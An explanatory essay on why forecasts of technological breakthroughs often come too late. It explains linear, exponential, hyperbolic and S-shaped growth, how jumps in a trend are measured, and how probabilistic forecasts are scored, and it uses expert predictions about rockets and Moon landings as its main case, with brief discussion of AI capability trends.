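# Sudden and steady technological progress, and why forecasts of breakthroughs have often come too late

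## What do linear and discontinuous progress mean, and when is a forecast too late?

Technological forecasting means predicting how good a technology will be at a future date, or when a new capability will first exist. The most common method is extrapolation, in which the forecaster extends the record of past progress into the future. This works well for technologies that improve along a steady trend but badly for those that advance in bursts. Rocketry, for example, went from a German missile that climbed 85 kilometres in 1942 to a crewed landing on the Moon in 1969, though leading experts had called such flights remote or impossible. Forecasters now disagree about which pattern artificial intelligence (AI) follows, partly over the facts and partly because people use "exponential", "discontinuous" and "underestimate" in several senses.

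### Four growth curves

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount every year, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. S-shaped growth is roughly exponential at first, then slows and levels off near a ceiling.

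In linear growth, dN/dt, the growth of a quantity N per unit of time, is constant. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives equations for three other kinds of growth. In exponential growth, dN/dt = N/T, where T is a constant, so growth is proportional to N. Logistic growth, the standard S-curve, multiplies N/T by (1 − N/K), which shrinks to zero as N nears the ceiling K. In hyperbolic growth, dN/dt = N²/C, where C is a constant, and the solution N = C/(t* − t) becomes infinite when the time t reaches t*.

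The four curves below all start at 100 and all pass through 200 in year 10.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped (ceiling 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 141 | 133 | 146 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 15 | 250 | 283 | 400 | 254 |
| 20 | 300 | 400 | infinite | 300 |
| 30 | 400 | 800 | – | 360 |
| 40 | 500 | 1,600 | – | 386 |

Someone with slightly noisy measurements from the first decade could not tell the curves apart. Ten years later, their values range from 300 to infinity. The S-curve and the straight line stay within a few units of each other for all twenty years, because an S-curve is nearly straight around its midpoint.

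The exponential curve bends upward on an ordinary chart but is straight on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal space to equal multiples. The step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 800 to 1,600, and this curve doubles every ten years, so the logarithm of N rises by the same 1/T each year. On a logarithmic scale, a hyperbola still bends upward, while linear growth flattens as it rises.

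A forecaster who mistakes the exponential for a straight line falls further and further behind. A line drawn through the data in year 10 rises by 10 a year. It reaches 400 ten years after the real curve does, 800 forty years after, and 1,600 110 years after. Redrawing the line every decade with the latest rate helps only a little. Each new ten-year forecast is a quarter too low, and the absolute gap between the forecast and the real value doubles every time.

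Choosing too steep a curve is just as easy, and human population can illustrate both mistakes. Yakovenko finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, and that curve, continued to the present, gives about 0.2 billion people, a fortieth of the real number. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly 2,000 years of estimates, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) revisited the forecast when the day came, with just over 8 billion people alive. The exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday), and the fitted date had an error of five and a half years either way, which retellings often leave out. The curve matched the population fairly well until about 1993, after which people had fewer children than it required. With the constant that Yakovenko quotes from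 the 1960 paper, 180 billion person-years, the hyperbola gives 18 billion people ten years before its end date, more than twice the actual figure.

The same dispute arises over measurements of AI. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates AI models by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR fits an exponential to these figures. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the same data and put its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. It acknowledged that data alone could not rule out either shape. Later data went against the S-curve. A logistic S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, and models of mid-2025 had time horizons of a few hours at most. By April 2026 METR's figure was roughly 17 hours, according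 to Globaia, although METR treats readings above 16 hours as less reliable. Ge and colleagues had meant their curve as a warning that forecasts are fragile, and said they were not making a rigorous forecast themselves.

A close fit to old data is therefore weak evidence for a curve. A better test is to fit the curve to only the early data and check how well it predicts the rest. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the AI-measurement institute Epoch AI, did this with eight candidate curves for each data series and recorded how far each curve missed the later points. It then added one more point to the early data and repeated the test.

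Whether progress looks steady depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, accept that METR's plot shows exponential growth up to its last point in May 2026. But they estimate that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though these tenfold steps look equal on the chart.

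### How large is a jump?

A discontinuity, or jump, is a single advance far above what the past trend implied. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures its size in years:

jump = (actual gain − expected gain) ÷ past yearly rate

In the group's example, a quantity stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. The expected gain over the five years was only 10 units, so the quantity grew by 190 more than expected, which is a jump of 190 ÷ 2 = 95 years.

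The size of the jump depends on which curve the analyst thinks the quantity was following. Suppose the quantity had climbed from 100 to 600 over the previous 250 years, which is also an average of 2 units a year. On a straight line, going from 600 to 800 would take 100 years. The quantity got there in five, so the jump is 95 years. An exponential through the same points grows by about 0.72% a year and takes 40 years to get from 600 to 800, which makes the jump 35 years. A hyperbola takes only 12.5 years, which makes it 7.5. AI Impacts counts jumps of at least ten years and calls those of at least a hundred large, so this jump is just short of large if the earlier trend was a straight line and too small to count if it was a hyperbola.

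In real cases, the size of a jump also depends heavily on the trend used to measure it. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s about five times as heavy as any before it, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). Record times for circling the globe present the same difficulty. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* puts a 1931 record 11 years ahead by one estimate and 40.5 by another. One of Sempere's models implied a date within a year of the first cosmonaut's flight, but the same model would eventually have predicted negative travel times.

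Measuring jumps in years lets a historian compare ships with explosives, but it also makes a jump look larger when earlier progress was slow. If the quantity in the example had been growing by 20 units a year, the same leap to 800 would have been a jump of 5 years. A very large figure can therefore come from a brilliant invention or from a field where almost nothing had happened before.

AI Impacts researchers assume a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly show something else, and in doubtful cases they lean towards exponential. They calculate the past rate of progress as the average between the first and last points of the chosen period. If a technology stalls for a century and then makes all the missing progress at once, they don't record a jump, because it has only caught up. They reserve the term "robust discontinuity" for a jump from a trend clear enough that no plausible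 continuation of it would have reached the new point. One researcher judges whether a jump meets this standard. That judgement is important because many data series are so sparse or noisy that a point well off the best-guess line isn't surprising.

In *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, Park and Magee (2016) doubt that jumps in performance exist in any strict sense. They argue that performance improves exponentially over the long run in every field that quantitative studies have covered, and they suspect that apparent leaps in fast-moving fields reflect missing data points. They define a discontinuity as a break in the knowledge behind a technology, and they look for such breaks in patent citations. A break of this kind can occur while the technology's performance improves smoothly.

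### Jumps, changes of slope and surprises

A jump raises the level of a series once. A change of slope is a lasting rise or fall in the rate of progress, with or without a jump. The earlier series stood at 600 and grew by 2 units a year. If its rate doubles to 4, no single yearly measurement looks remarkable, because each adds only one year to the lead over the old trend. After 25 years the series is 25 years ahead, and the lead is still growing. If the series instead leaps to 800 and then returns to 2 units a year, the lead stays at 95 years permanently. Forecasters can correct for a pure jump by restarting the old line from the new level, but after a change of slope that line would immediately be wrong again.

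AI progress is a recent example of a change of slope. Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

Jumps and sharp changes in the rate of progress often occur together. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reviews the AI Impacts cases and finds 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should also expect faster progress afterwards.

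A process that speeds itself up is harder to classify. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers AI systems that help to improve AI, so that each step makes the next one faster. It concludes that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, however fast it went. World economic output is hard to classify for the same reason. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* points out that 10,000 years of output fit one hyperbola, which makes the growth continuous, but that the industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia. For forecasting, the label matters less than whether ordinary extrapolation from the earlier data would have predicted the change.

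Progress can be surprising without being discontinuous, because surprise depends on what people believed. Physicists had understood the accepted theory of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, to rule out the effect above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers found it near that limit in a ceramic, where few had thought to look. The discovery won a Nobel Prize, but Grace judges that it was surprising mainly for theoretical reasons and was not radically above the temperature trend. The big jump came a year later, with a related material that worked above 90 kelvin. A discontinuity can also be predictable. Intercontinental missiles enormously increased the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic, and Grace thinks that anyone who had followed the steady rise in rocket speeds could have predicted it.

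### Late and early forecasts

A forecast is late if it predicts an event later than it happened, or slower progress than occurred, and early if it does the opposite. Someone who expected the first Moon landing in 2000 made a forecast that was 31 years late. Von Foerster's hyperbola was an early forecast. The word "underestimate" is ambiguous here, because the person who said 2000 underestimated the pace of progress but overestimated the wait. "Underestimated timing" means a late forecast.

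We can tell that a forecast was too early once its date passes without the event, but we can't tell that a forecast was too late until the event happens. A claim that something is impossible is the extreme case of a late forecast. No date can ever confirm it, and if someone later does the thing, the error can't be measured in years.

### Judging forecasts that contain a probability

Careful forecasters usually give either the probability that something will happen by a certain year or a median date, the year by which they think it is as likely as not to have happened. Even if the forecaster is perfect, half of all events should happen before their median dates, so an early event doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong.

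Suppose that in 1950 a forecaster had given a Moon landing a 10% chance by 1970, 50% by 2000 and 90% by 2050. The 1969 landing came 31 years before the median, within the period to which the forecaster had given a 10% chance. A well-calibrated forecaster will see an event come that early in about one of every ten independent forecasts. Suppose also that a rival had given a 50% chance by 1970. A landing by then was five times as likely under the rival's forecast, which is evidence that the rival had the better model. But a reader who beforehand thought the first forecaster nine times as likely to have the better model should still prefer that forecaster afterwards, at odds of nine to five.

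Several late forecasts are much stronger evidence of a bias than one, provided the events are independent. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the chance that three unrelated events all happen within the earliest 10% of the forecaster's probability range is one in a thousand. But a satellite, a crewed orbit and a Moon landing all depend on the same rockets, so being late on all three is closer to one mistake than three. Forecasts of rare events are also harder to judge, because waiting times vary widely even when the forecaster knows the yearly chance exactly.

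Scoring rules turn a record of such forecasts into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. When the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 10% scores 0.09 on average, while a forecast of 0% scores 0.10 and one of 50% scores 0.25. Statisticians call the Brier score proper because forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of zero and it happens, the penalty is infinite.

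One can test whether a forecaster's dates tend to be too late by counting how many events happened before the forecaster's median date. With 20 independent forecasts, 15 or more events would happen that early by luck only about 2% of the time. The count must include events that have not happened yet. Suppose 20 forecasts each have a median of 2050, and we check them in 2026. Every event that has already happened came before its median, so counting only those events would make every forecast counted look too late, however accurate the others turn out to be.

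## What did experts predict about spaceflight from the 1940s on, and what happened?

The American physicist Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in March 1926. It weighed 10 pounds, flew for a few seconds and rose 41 feet, as *Scientific American* noted when it reprinted Goddard's *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (1921) for the centenary. Forty-three years later, two astronauts walked on the Moon. Between those events, several senior scientists in Britain and the United States said publicly that long-range missiles, space travel or a Moon landing were impossible or very far off. Some got the physics wrong. Others had the physics roughly right but underestimated how much governments would spend, which enthusiasts in the 1960s overestimated.

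### Objections before the war

The crudest objection was that a rocket in space has nothing to push against. A *New York Times* editorial raised it against Goddard, who fired a revolver in a vacuum to show that it still recoiled. Carter's *Rockets to the Moon* collects other doubts from the period. In 1927 the astronomer William Pickering thought the only feasible way to get to the Moon was through the eyepiece of a telescope. T. O'Conor Sloane, who edited the magazine *Amazing Stories* and published many tales of interplanetary travel, believed that the acceleration would crush the pilot. That question stayed open until the centrifuge experiments and test flights of the late 1950s. In 1938, after Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion caused a panic, the news agency Science Service reassured the public that no rocket could carry enough fuel to leave even Mars, where gravity is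 weaker than on Earth.

Fuel was the serious difficulty. In 1926 A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter moving at escape velocity, the speed an object needs to leave the Earth for good, carries 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew of, releases fewer than 1,500 calories per gram. He concluded that nitroglycerine couldn't lift even itself away from the Earth, let alone a payload.

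In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke replied that the sums were right, but that a rocket doesn't carry all its fuel to the Moon. It burns nearly all of it close to the Earth and passes the energy on to a small payload. If each gram of fuel holds a tenth of the energy needed to deliver a gram of payload, the rocket needs at least ten grams of fuel for every gram it delivers. Clarke added that kerosene burned with liquid oxygen holds much more energy than nitroglycerine, as the rocket pioneers had pointed out years earlier (excerpted at length in Arsov, *Quotes*, 2025).

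### The rocket equation

How much fuel a rocket really needs follows from the conservation of momentum, and *Calculating a journey to Mars with introductory physics* (2026) gives the derivation. Suppose a rocket of mass m throws a small mass of gas, dm, backwards at a speed v_e relative to itself. The rocket gains as much forward momentum as the gas carries away, so its speed rises by v_e × dm/m. As the fuel burns, m falls, and each further kilogram of gas adds more speed than the last. Adding up all these small gains, from the starting mass m0 to the final mass m1, gives

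Δv = v_e ln(m0/m1)

Here Δv is the total change in speed, v_e is the exhaust speed and ln is the natural logarithm. Engineers call m0/m1 the mass ratio. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation in 1903, so every forecaster discussed here could have used it.

Because a rocket's final speed grows with the logarithm of its mass ratio, high speeds require very large mass ratios. A rocket with a mass ratio of 2.72 reaches the speed of its exhaust. Going twice as fast takes a mass ratio of 7.4, and going three times as fast takes 20. Even a mass ratio of 1,000 gives only about seven times the exhaust speed.

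A trip to the Moon and back needs roughly 16 km/s in the ideal case. Leaving the Earth takes 11.2 km/s, slowing down to land on the Moon about 2.4, and leaving the Moon another 2.4. The returning capsule can lose its speed for nothing in the Earth's atmosphere. If it had to brake with its engines instead, the total would be about 27 km/s. These are the mass ratios for three exhaust speeds, before any losses to gravity or air resistance:

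| Journey | Δv | Exhaust at 2 km/s | Exhaust at 3 km/s | Exhaust at 4.4 km/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from the Earth | 11.2 km/s | 270 | 42 | 13 |
| Moon and back, braking in the air | 16 km/s | 3,000 | 200 | 40 |
| Moon and back, braking with engines | 27.2 km/s | 800,000 | 8,700 | 480 |

The German V-2 missile of the Second World War had an exhaust speed of about 2.25 km/s, while good hydrogen-burning engines now reach about 4.4 km/s. That difference alone cuts the starting mass for the ordinary round trip by a factor of more than thirty. People who agreed about the equation could therefore disagree about whether the journey was practical if they had different engines or routes in mind.

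### Staging

No engineer can build a single rocket with a mass ratio of 200. Clarke discussed the practical limits in *Interplanetary Flight* (1950), excerpted in Arsov's *Quotes* (2015). The V-2 had a mass ratio of just over 3 with its warhead. Clarke thought that 7.4 would be a considerable feat and that 20 was impracticable, because the tanks, engines and payload together could make up only 5% of the weight. He also put the maximum exhaust speed of any chemical rocket near 4.5 km/s. A single rocket could therefore reach about 9 km/s at best, enough to circle the Earth but not to leave it.

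Staging gets around this limit by stacking several rockets. Each one drops away when its fuel runs out, so the next doesn't have to accelerate empty tanks. The final speed is the sum of the speeds the stages add, while the overall mass ratio is the product of their mass ratios.

Suppose the exhaust speed is 3 km/s, and a stage's tanks and engines weigh a tenth as much as its fuel. A single-stage rocket then has a mass ratio of at most 11, even with no payload, and can reach at most 7.2 km/s. If each stage of a larger rocket has 10 tons of fuel and 1 ton of structure for every ton it lifts, the stack weighs 12 tons per ton lifted at ignition and 2 tons when the fuel is gone. The mass ratio is therefore 6, and the stage adds 5.4 km/s. Three such stages give 16.1 km/s, enough for the Moon and back. Each stage makes the whole stack twelve times as heavy, so the rocket weighs 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728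 tons at launch for every ton that comes home.

That is a huge machine, but it isn't absurd. Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that launched the Apollo missions, weighed about 2,900 tons and brought back a capsule of about 5 tons, a ratio of roughly 600 to 1. It did better than the example because its upper stages burned hydrogen and the astronauts landed in a small craft while their ship for the trip home stayed in lunar orbit.

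### Campbell's million tons

In January 1941 J. W. Campbell, a Canadian astronomer at the University of Alberta (not the science-fiction editor of the same name), published "Rocket Flight to the Moon" in the *Philosophical Magazine*. He concluded that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it brought back. Clarke, who retold the episode in *Profiles of the Future*, put the correct figure for the engines of about 1960 at very roughly one ton per pound, which makes Campbell's estimate too high by a factor of about a million.

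Clarke objected to two of Campbell's assumptions, not to his mathematics. Campbell had assumed a route that wasted a great deal of energy, and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground.

A rocket climbing straight up loses about 0.6 km/s to gravity every minute, so accelerating slowly wastes fuel. If its net upward acceleration is n times that of gravity, it needs v/(ng) seconds to reach a speed v and loses v/n in that time, so the engines must supply v(1 + 1/n). With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, leaving the Earth takes a mass ratio of 42 if the burn is instantaneous, 88 if the rocket accelerates at 5 g, 1,750 at 1 g and 73,000 at half a g. In the limiting case, as Clarke noted, the rocket has just enough thrust to hover above its launch pad until the fuel is gone. Real launchers start slowly but soon tip towards the horizontal,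 which keeps the loss to between 1 and 2 km/s.

A million tons to the pound is a ratio of about 2.2 billion to 1, and by the rocket equation a rocket with that mass ratio reaches 21.5 times its exhaust speed. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, that is 65 km/s, four times what the journey requires. Assumptions like the ones Clarke criticised can easily add up to an error this large. A rocket that climbed vertically at 1 g, and on its return braked at 1 g all the way down, would need about 50 km/s for the whole trip. With the V-2's exhaust speed, its mass ratio would be about 5 billion. These assumptions are illustrative, not Campbell's own, but they show how careful arithmetic could lead to such a rocket. The mass ratio grows exponentially with the required speed, so at an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, overestimating the required speed fourfold multiplies the mass ratio by about ten million.

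In the paper's conclusion, Campbell acknowledged that negative predictions are dangerous, but then used the result to dismiss a more hopeful view. The calculation had ruled out only one bad way of flying to the Moon. To show that the Moon was out of reach, Campbell would have had to show that no better way existed. Two years earlier, the British Interplanetary Society, a group of amateurs, had already published a better way.

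### The V-2

Soon after Campbell's paper appeared, a German army team under Walter Dornberger and Wernher von Braun was building large liquid-fuelled rockets at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. On 3 October 1942 their prototype reached an altitude of 90 kilometres (56 miles), according to *The Province of All Mankind*, though other accounts give 85 kilometres. Dornberger told colleagues that the spaceship had been born that day. The German army began firing the production version, the V-2, in September 1944, and more than 500 hit London.

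Two obstacles that had looked permanent to outsiders disappeared at Peenemünde. The first was a lack of money. Goddard had done the early work on a grant of about $11,000, whereas the German War Department spent £35 million on the site, according to figures from Clarke that Carter quotes. The second was the lack of a powerful enough fuel pump. In the late 1930s the British Interplanetary Society had designed its Moon rocket around 2,250 solid-fuel motors, although it knew that liquid fuels were better. The members had calculated how many tons of liquid the main engines would burn each second, Clarke recalled in Smithsonian magazine's *H.M.S. Moon Rocket*, and "no one could imagine pumps that could handle that". Von Braun's team soon solved this problem in secret.

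Lord Cherwell, the physicist who advised Winston Churchill on science, doubted that the weapon existed. Clarke records that Cherwell told the government in 1943 that it was only a propaganda rumour. The rocket had already flown by then, so this was a mistake about the present rather than a failed forecast. But if a well-informed physicist could reject a working rocket on technical grounds, those grounds were a poor guide to what rockets would do next.

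### Missiles that could cross an ocean

During a defence debate in May 1945, Cherwell told the House of Lords that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90% fuel and could carry almost no payload. The rocket equation supports this figure. To travel 3,000 miles, a rocket must reach about 5.8 km/s. At the V-2's exhaust speed, that requires a mass ratio of 13, or 92% fuel. According to Clarke, Cherwell left his listeners to conclude that such a weapon would be wholly impracticable.

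That would have been true of a warhead filled with ordinary explosive. But an atomic bomb is worth delivering even if the rocket weighs dozens of times as much as the bomb. Cherwell knew about the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, but could hardly mention it in public two months before the first test. The speech may therefore be weak evidence of what Cherwell privately expected.

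Vannevar Bush had run the American scientific war effort. On 3 December 1945, four months after Hiroshima, he told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and accurately hit a city was "impossible for many years". He felt confident that nobody would build one "for a very long period of time to come", and wished the American public would stop thinking about it. The quotations come from Arsov's extracts from Clarke.

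By then anyone who knew that the bomb weighed about five tons could estimate the size of the missile needed to carry it. Clarke puts it at about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the V-2. The American and Soviet governments drew different conclusions from the same number. The United States largely dropped long-range rockets for almost half a decade, until hydrogen bombs promised much lighter warheads. The Soviet Union built the big rocket, the R-7, which weighed about 270 tons and flew an intercontinental distance in August 1957, less than twelve years after Bush's testimony.

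Bush's forecast is hard to score because "many years" and "a very long period" are not specific dates, and twelve years is arguably many years. But Bush also said that people could leave the possibility out of their thinking, which was bad advice for anyone planning American defence in 1945. The forecast could also have helped make itself true, since a government that thought the missile was far off would not build it, though in this case a rival government did.

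### Woolley and De Forest

The first satellite came so soon because the Soviet Union had built an oversized missile. By the time Soviet engineers had perfected the R-7, their bombs no longer needed so large a rocket, but the R-7 was powerful enough to put a payload into orbit. It launched Sputnik 1 on 4 October 1957.

Richard Woolley became famous for dismissing spaceflight shortly before it happened. In 1936 he reviewed the first English book on astronautics for *Nature* and rejected its scheme as "essentially impracticable". The book's author had reminded readers that people once thought aeroplanes impossible too, but Woolley called the analogy misleading. Twenty years later, when he arrived in England to become Astronomer Royal, he told the press that space travel was "utter bilge".

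Clarke's retelling leaves out Woolley's reason. In the fuller version printed in January 1956, Woolley added that nobody would ever put up enough money for such a thing, and that astronomers would learn more by spending the same sum on good telescopes. This was mostly a forecast about budgets. It also concerned people travelling in space, so it was refuted by Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth on 12 April 1961, five years after the remark, and not, as is usually claimed, by Sputnik. Clarke does credit Woolley with suggesting, in the 1936 review, that rockets could carry instruments above the atmosphere to observe ultraviolet light, which satellites later did.

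Lee De Forest, who invented the vacuum tube that made modern radio possible, went further than Woolley. In February 1957 he told the Voice of America that sending people to the Moon and bringing them back "will never occur regardless of all future scientific advances". Snopes' *Did the ‘Father of Radio’ Say Man Would Never Reach the Moon?* (2019) found the statement in an Associated Press report of the time. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, a little over twelve years later.

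In the same interview, De Forest correctly predicted that the first artificial satellite would be launched that year. De Forest also expected television across the oceans within ten years, using relay stations and signals bounced off the upper atmosphere. It came in 1962, five years early, but by satellite. De Forest was therefore right about the next few months and wrong about the next dozen years, even though the technologies were closely related. The Moon forecast went wrong mainly because it ruled out a landing "regardless of all future scientific advances", which would require knowing about every rocket that anyone might build, rather than only the rockets that already existed.

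Some sceptics gave better arguments. The British astronomer J. G. Porter, whose doubts Time magazine reported after the war, accepted that the general idea of space travel was sound and thought that a satellite might be possible soon, but he worried about navigation. An error of five feet per second in the initial speed might make a spaceship miss the Moon, and the crew would have no known way to measure their speed or direction. Both points were fair, and engineers dealt with them by tracking the Apollo spacecraft by radio from the ground and correcting its course with short burns. Porter believed that only a compact atomic engine could free crews from such intricate steering. Hopes for atomic engines were common at the time. Time's *Interplanetary Travel* quoted a calculation that a 100-ton ship would need nearly 8,000 tons of gasoline and liquid oxygen to leave the Earth, and then suggested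 uranium as the solution. The Apollo missions used chemical fuel for the whole trip.

### The enthusiasts' dates

People who believed in spaceflight also expected it to take longer than it did. In 1924 a reviewer for *Nature* thought it daring to suggest that the rocket pioneer Hermann Oberth's scheme might come true before the human race became extinct, but the first Moon landing came twenty years before Oberth died.

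Clarke's forecasts are the best test, because he knew the engineering and wrote down dates. In his novel *Prelude to Space*, written in 1947, the first rocket hits the Moon in 1959, crewed satellites follow in 1970, and a Moon landing takes place in 1978. The first date was exactly right, but the other two events happened nine years earlier than he had predicted. Clarke recalled that most people in 1947 thought his dates wildly optimistic. In 1945 he had described the communications satellite but did not try to patent it, never imagining that working models would exist within twenty years.

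Clarke's late dates did not come from doubts about the hardware. While he was teaching at an air force radio school during the war, someone asked how big a Moon rocket would be. He said it would be as tall as St Paul's Cathedral. Centauri Dreams' *Clarke* (2013) notes that this is within a few feet of the height of the Saturn V.

Some enthusiasts' forecasts were too early. The British Interplanetary Society's 1939 design called for a six-stage rocket of 1,000 tons that would land three people on the Moon in a ship of about one ton. The members thought that a mission could start within 15 years if they had £200,000. Taken as a forecast, that meant 1954, 15 years before the first Moon landing. The design's total weight and use of staging were reasonable, but its bundles of solid-fuel motors would not have worked.

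The Society's cost estimate was much less accurate than its predicted date. After the war, the optimistic engineers whom Porter was answering asked for $4 billion and an effort like the atomic bomb project. Apollo alone cost $25 billion, half of what NASA, the American space agency, had spent since its founding, according to The Nation's *What Price Moondust?*. That is six times the engineers' figure and thousands of times the Society's, even after allowing for inflation. Clarke later admitted that spaceflight's promoters had underestimated the cost, and said the true figure would have discouraged them completely in the 1930s, because no one then could have believed such sums would ever be available.

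The errors in time and cost are connected. If Clarke had known the cost in 1947, it would have been sensible to predict a landing later than 1978, which would have made his forecast worse. Neither Clarke nor Woolley foresaw that two superpowers would treat spaceflight as a contest, and a forecaster in 1947 could not have predicted this from any knowledge of rockets. President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after Gagarin's flight, having asked advisers for a dramatic space programme that the country could win.

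### Jumps in the altitude record

Forecasters would have been even further off if they had ignored the experts and extrapolated from the record of the greatest height reached by any human-made object, which AI Impacts has measured.

The researchers found a jump of 120 years in 1942, when the V-2 reached twice the height of about 42 kilometres that projectiles from a long-range gun had reached during the shelling of Paris in 1918. At the earlier pace of some 300 metres a year, the gain of 43 kilometres would have taken about 144 years, which is 120 more than the 24 it took. In 1944 a V-2 climbed to about 175 kilometres, well into space by the usual definition, which was a further jump of 11 years.

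The third jump, of 35 years, came in October 1957, twelve days after Sputnik's launch, when American scientists used explosive charges on a sounding rocket to fire small metal pellets fast enough to leave the Earth. AI Impacts credits the pellets with an altitude of 864,000 kilometres, which is how far something moving at 10 km/s travels in a day. This figure is an estimate, since nobody tracked the pellets that far, and a stricter definition of altitude would exclude them.

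The 1957 record was the largest multiple of the one before it, but it represents a fairly modest number of years of progress at the earlier pace, because that pace now included the rockets of the 1940s. In 1942, the earlier pace was based on balloons and guns, which had progressed much more slowly.

In 1918, extending the straight-line trend of 300 metres a year would have put reaching the Moon, 384,000 kilometres away, more than a million years in the future. An exponential curve through the balloon record of 1803, at about 7 kilometres, and the shell of 1918 reaches the Moon around the year 2500. Clarke's date of 1978 was far closer than either, because he had considered what the rocket equation allowed and how large a machine it required, while the altitude record contained almost no information about rockets until the V-2 flew.

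### From Apollo to 2026

By the early 1960s, the people who had been right about spaceflight had considerable authority, and they used it to make forecasts that turned out far too early. Clarke's forecasts for the Moon, however, were close. *The perils of spaceflight prediction*, in The Space Review, describes his 1963 appearance on the BBC's astronomy programme *The Sky at Night*. He expected people to fly around the Moon in five to ten years and to land there around 1970, and he thought an American landing before 1970 very unlikely. Apollo 8 orbited the Moon in December 1968, and Apollo 11 landed seven months later, so Clarke was again slightly late.

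Clarke predicted that people would orbit Mars in 20 years and land there in 25, which meant 1988. The programme's host, Patrick Moore, thought that a lunar base would probably exist before the end of the century. Specialists polled in 1963 and 1964 expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. Nobody has yet built a lunar base or gone to Mars, so Clarke's date for the landing was at least 38 years too early.

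These forecasts were reasonable extrapolations. The first Moon landing came twelve years after the first satellite, so allowing another nineteen to reach Mars looked almost cautious. But that pace had depended on a level of spending that lasted only a few years. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at more than 4% in 1966, fell to about 1% by the mid-1970s and has since dropped below 0.5%. The Space Review points to the Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programmes, which competed for the same money, and asks whether anyone could have sustained so large an effort even without them.

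The main reason for the spending also disappeared once Apollo 11 had achieved Kennedy's aim of beating the Soviet Union to the Moon. NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, so Apollo 17, in December 1972, was the final one. Without a race, a mission to Mars had to compete with other projects on its merits, and it would have cost much more than Apollo. The Nation warned at the time that the planets were more than a hundred times as remote as the Moon in distance, time and cost.

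Robots further weakened the case for sending people into space. Clarke had argued in 1963 that automatic probes would sooner or later break down and that someone with a screwdriver would have to be there to mend them. Astronauts did repair the Hubble Space Telescope, but it was an exception. Robotic spacecraft turned out to be far cheaper than crewed ones, and by 1989 they had visited every planet from Mercury to Neptune, which Clarke had never expected to live to see. He had underestimated how soon robots would explore the planets, while expecting human spaceflight to advance faster than it did.

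Spaceflight might still have kept to the old timetable if launch costs had fallen quickly. Each Saturn V could fly only once, and NASA designed the partly reusable Space Shuttle to make access to orbit cheap and routine, with dozens of launches a year, but it never flew more than nine times in a year. Its 135 flights over three decades cost about $1.5 billion each, including all the programme's costs, and two ended in the deaths of everyone aboard. Prices fell sharply only when the American company SpaceX began to land and reuse its Falcon 9 boosters, after 2015. Sending a kilogram to orbit on a Falcon 9 costs roughly a twentieth of what it cost on the Shuttle. Cheaper launches have so far mostly carried satellites. NASA's current Moon rocket, like the Saturn V, can be used only once, and the agency's own auditor put the cost of each early launch at about $4 billion, including the capsule.

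Governments and companies have meanwhile gone on announcing dates:

| Year | Who set the target | Target | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | US Space Task Group | People on Mars as early as the 1980s | Not done |
| 1990 | President George H. W. Bush | People on Mars by 2019 | Not done |
| 2004 | President George W. Bush | Return to the Moon by 2020 | Not done |
| 2017 | Elon Musk, SpaceX | People sent to Mars in 2024 | Not done |
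| 2019 | Vice-President Mike Pence | Return to the Moon by 2024 | Flight around the Moon in 2026, no landing |

People often announce targets to raise money or hurry others along, so a target isn't quite a forecast. As forecasts, all five of these targets would have been too early.

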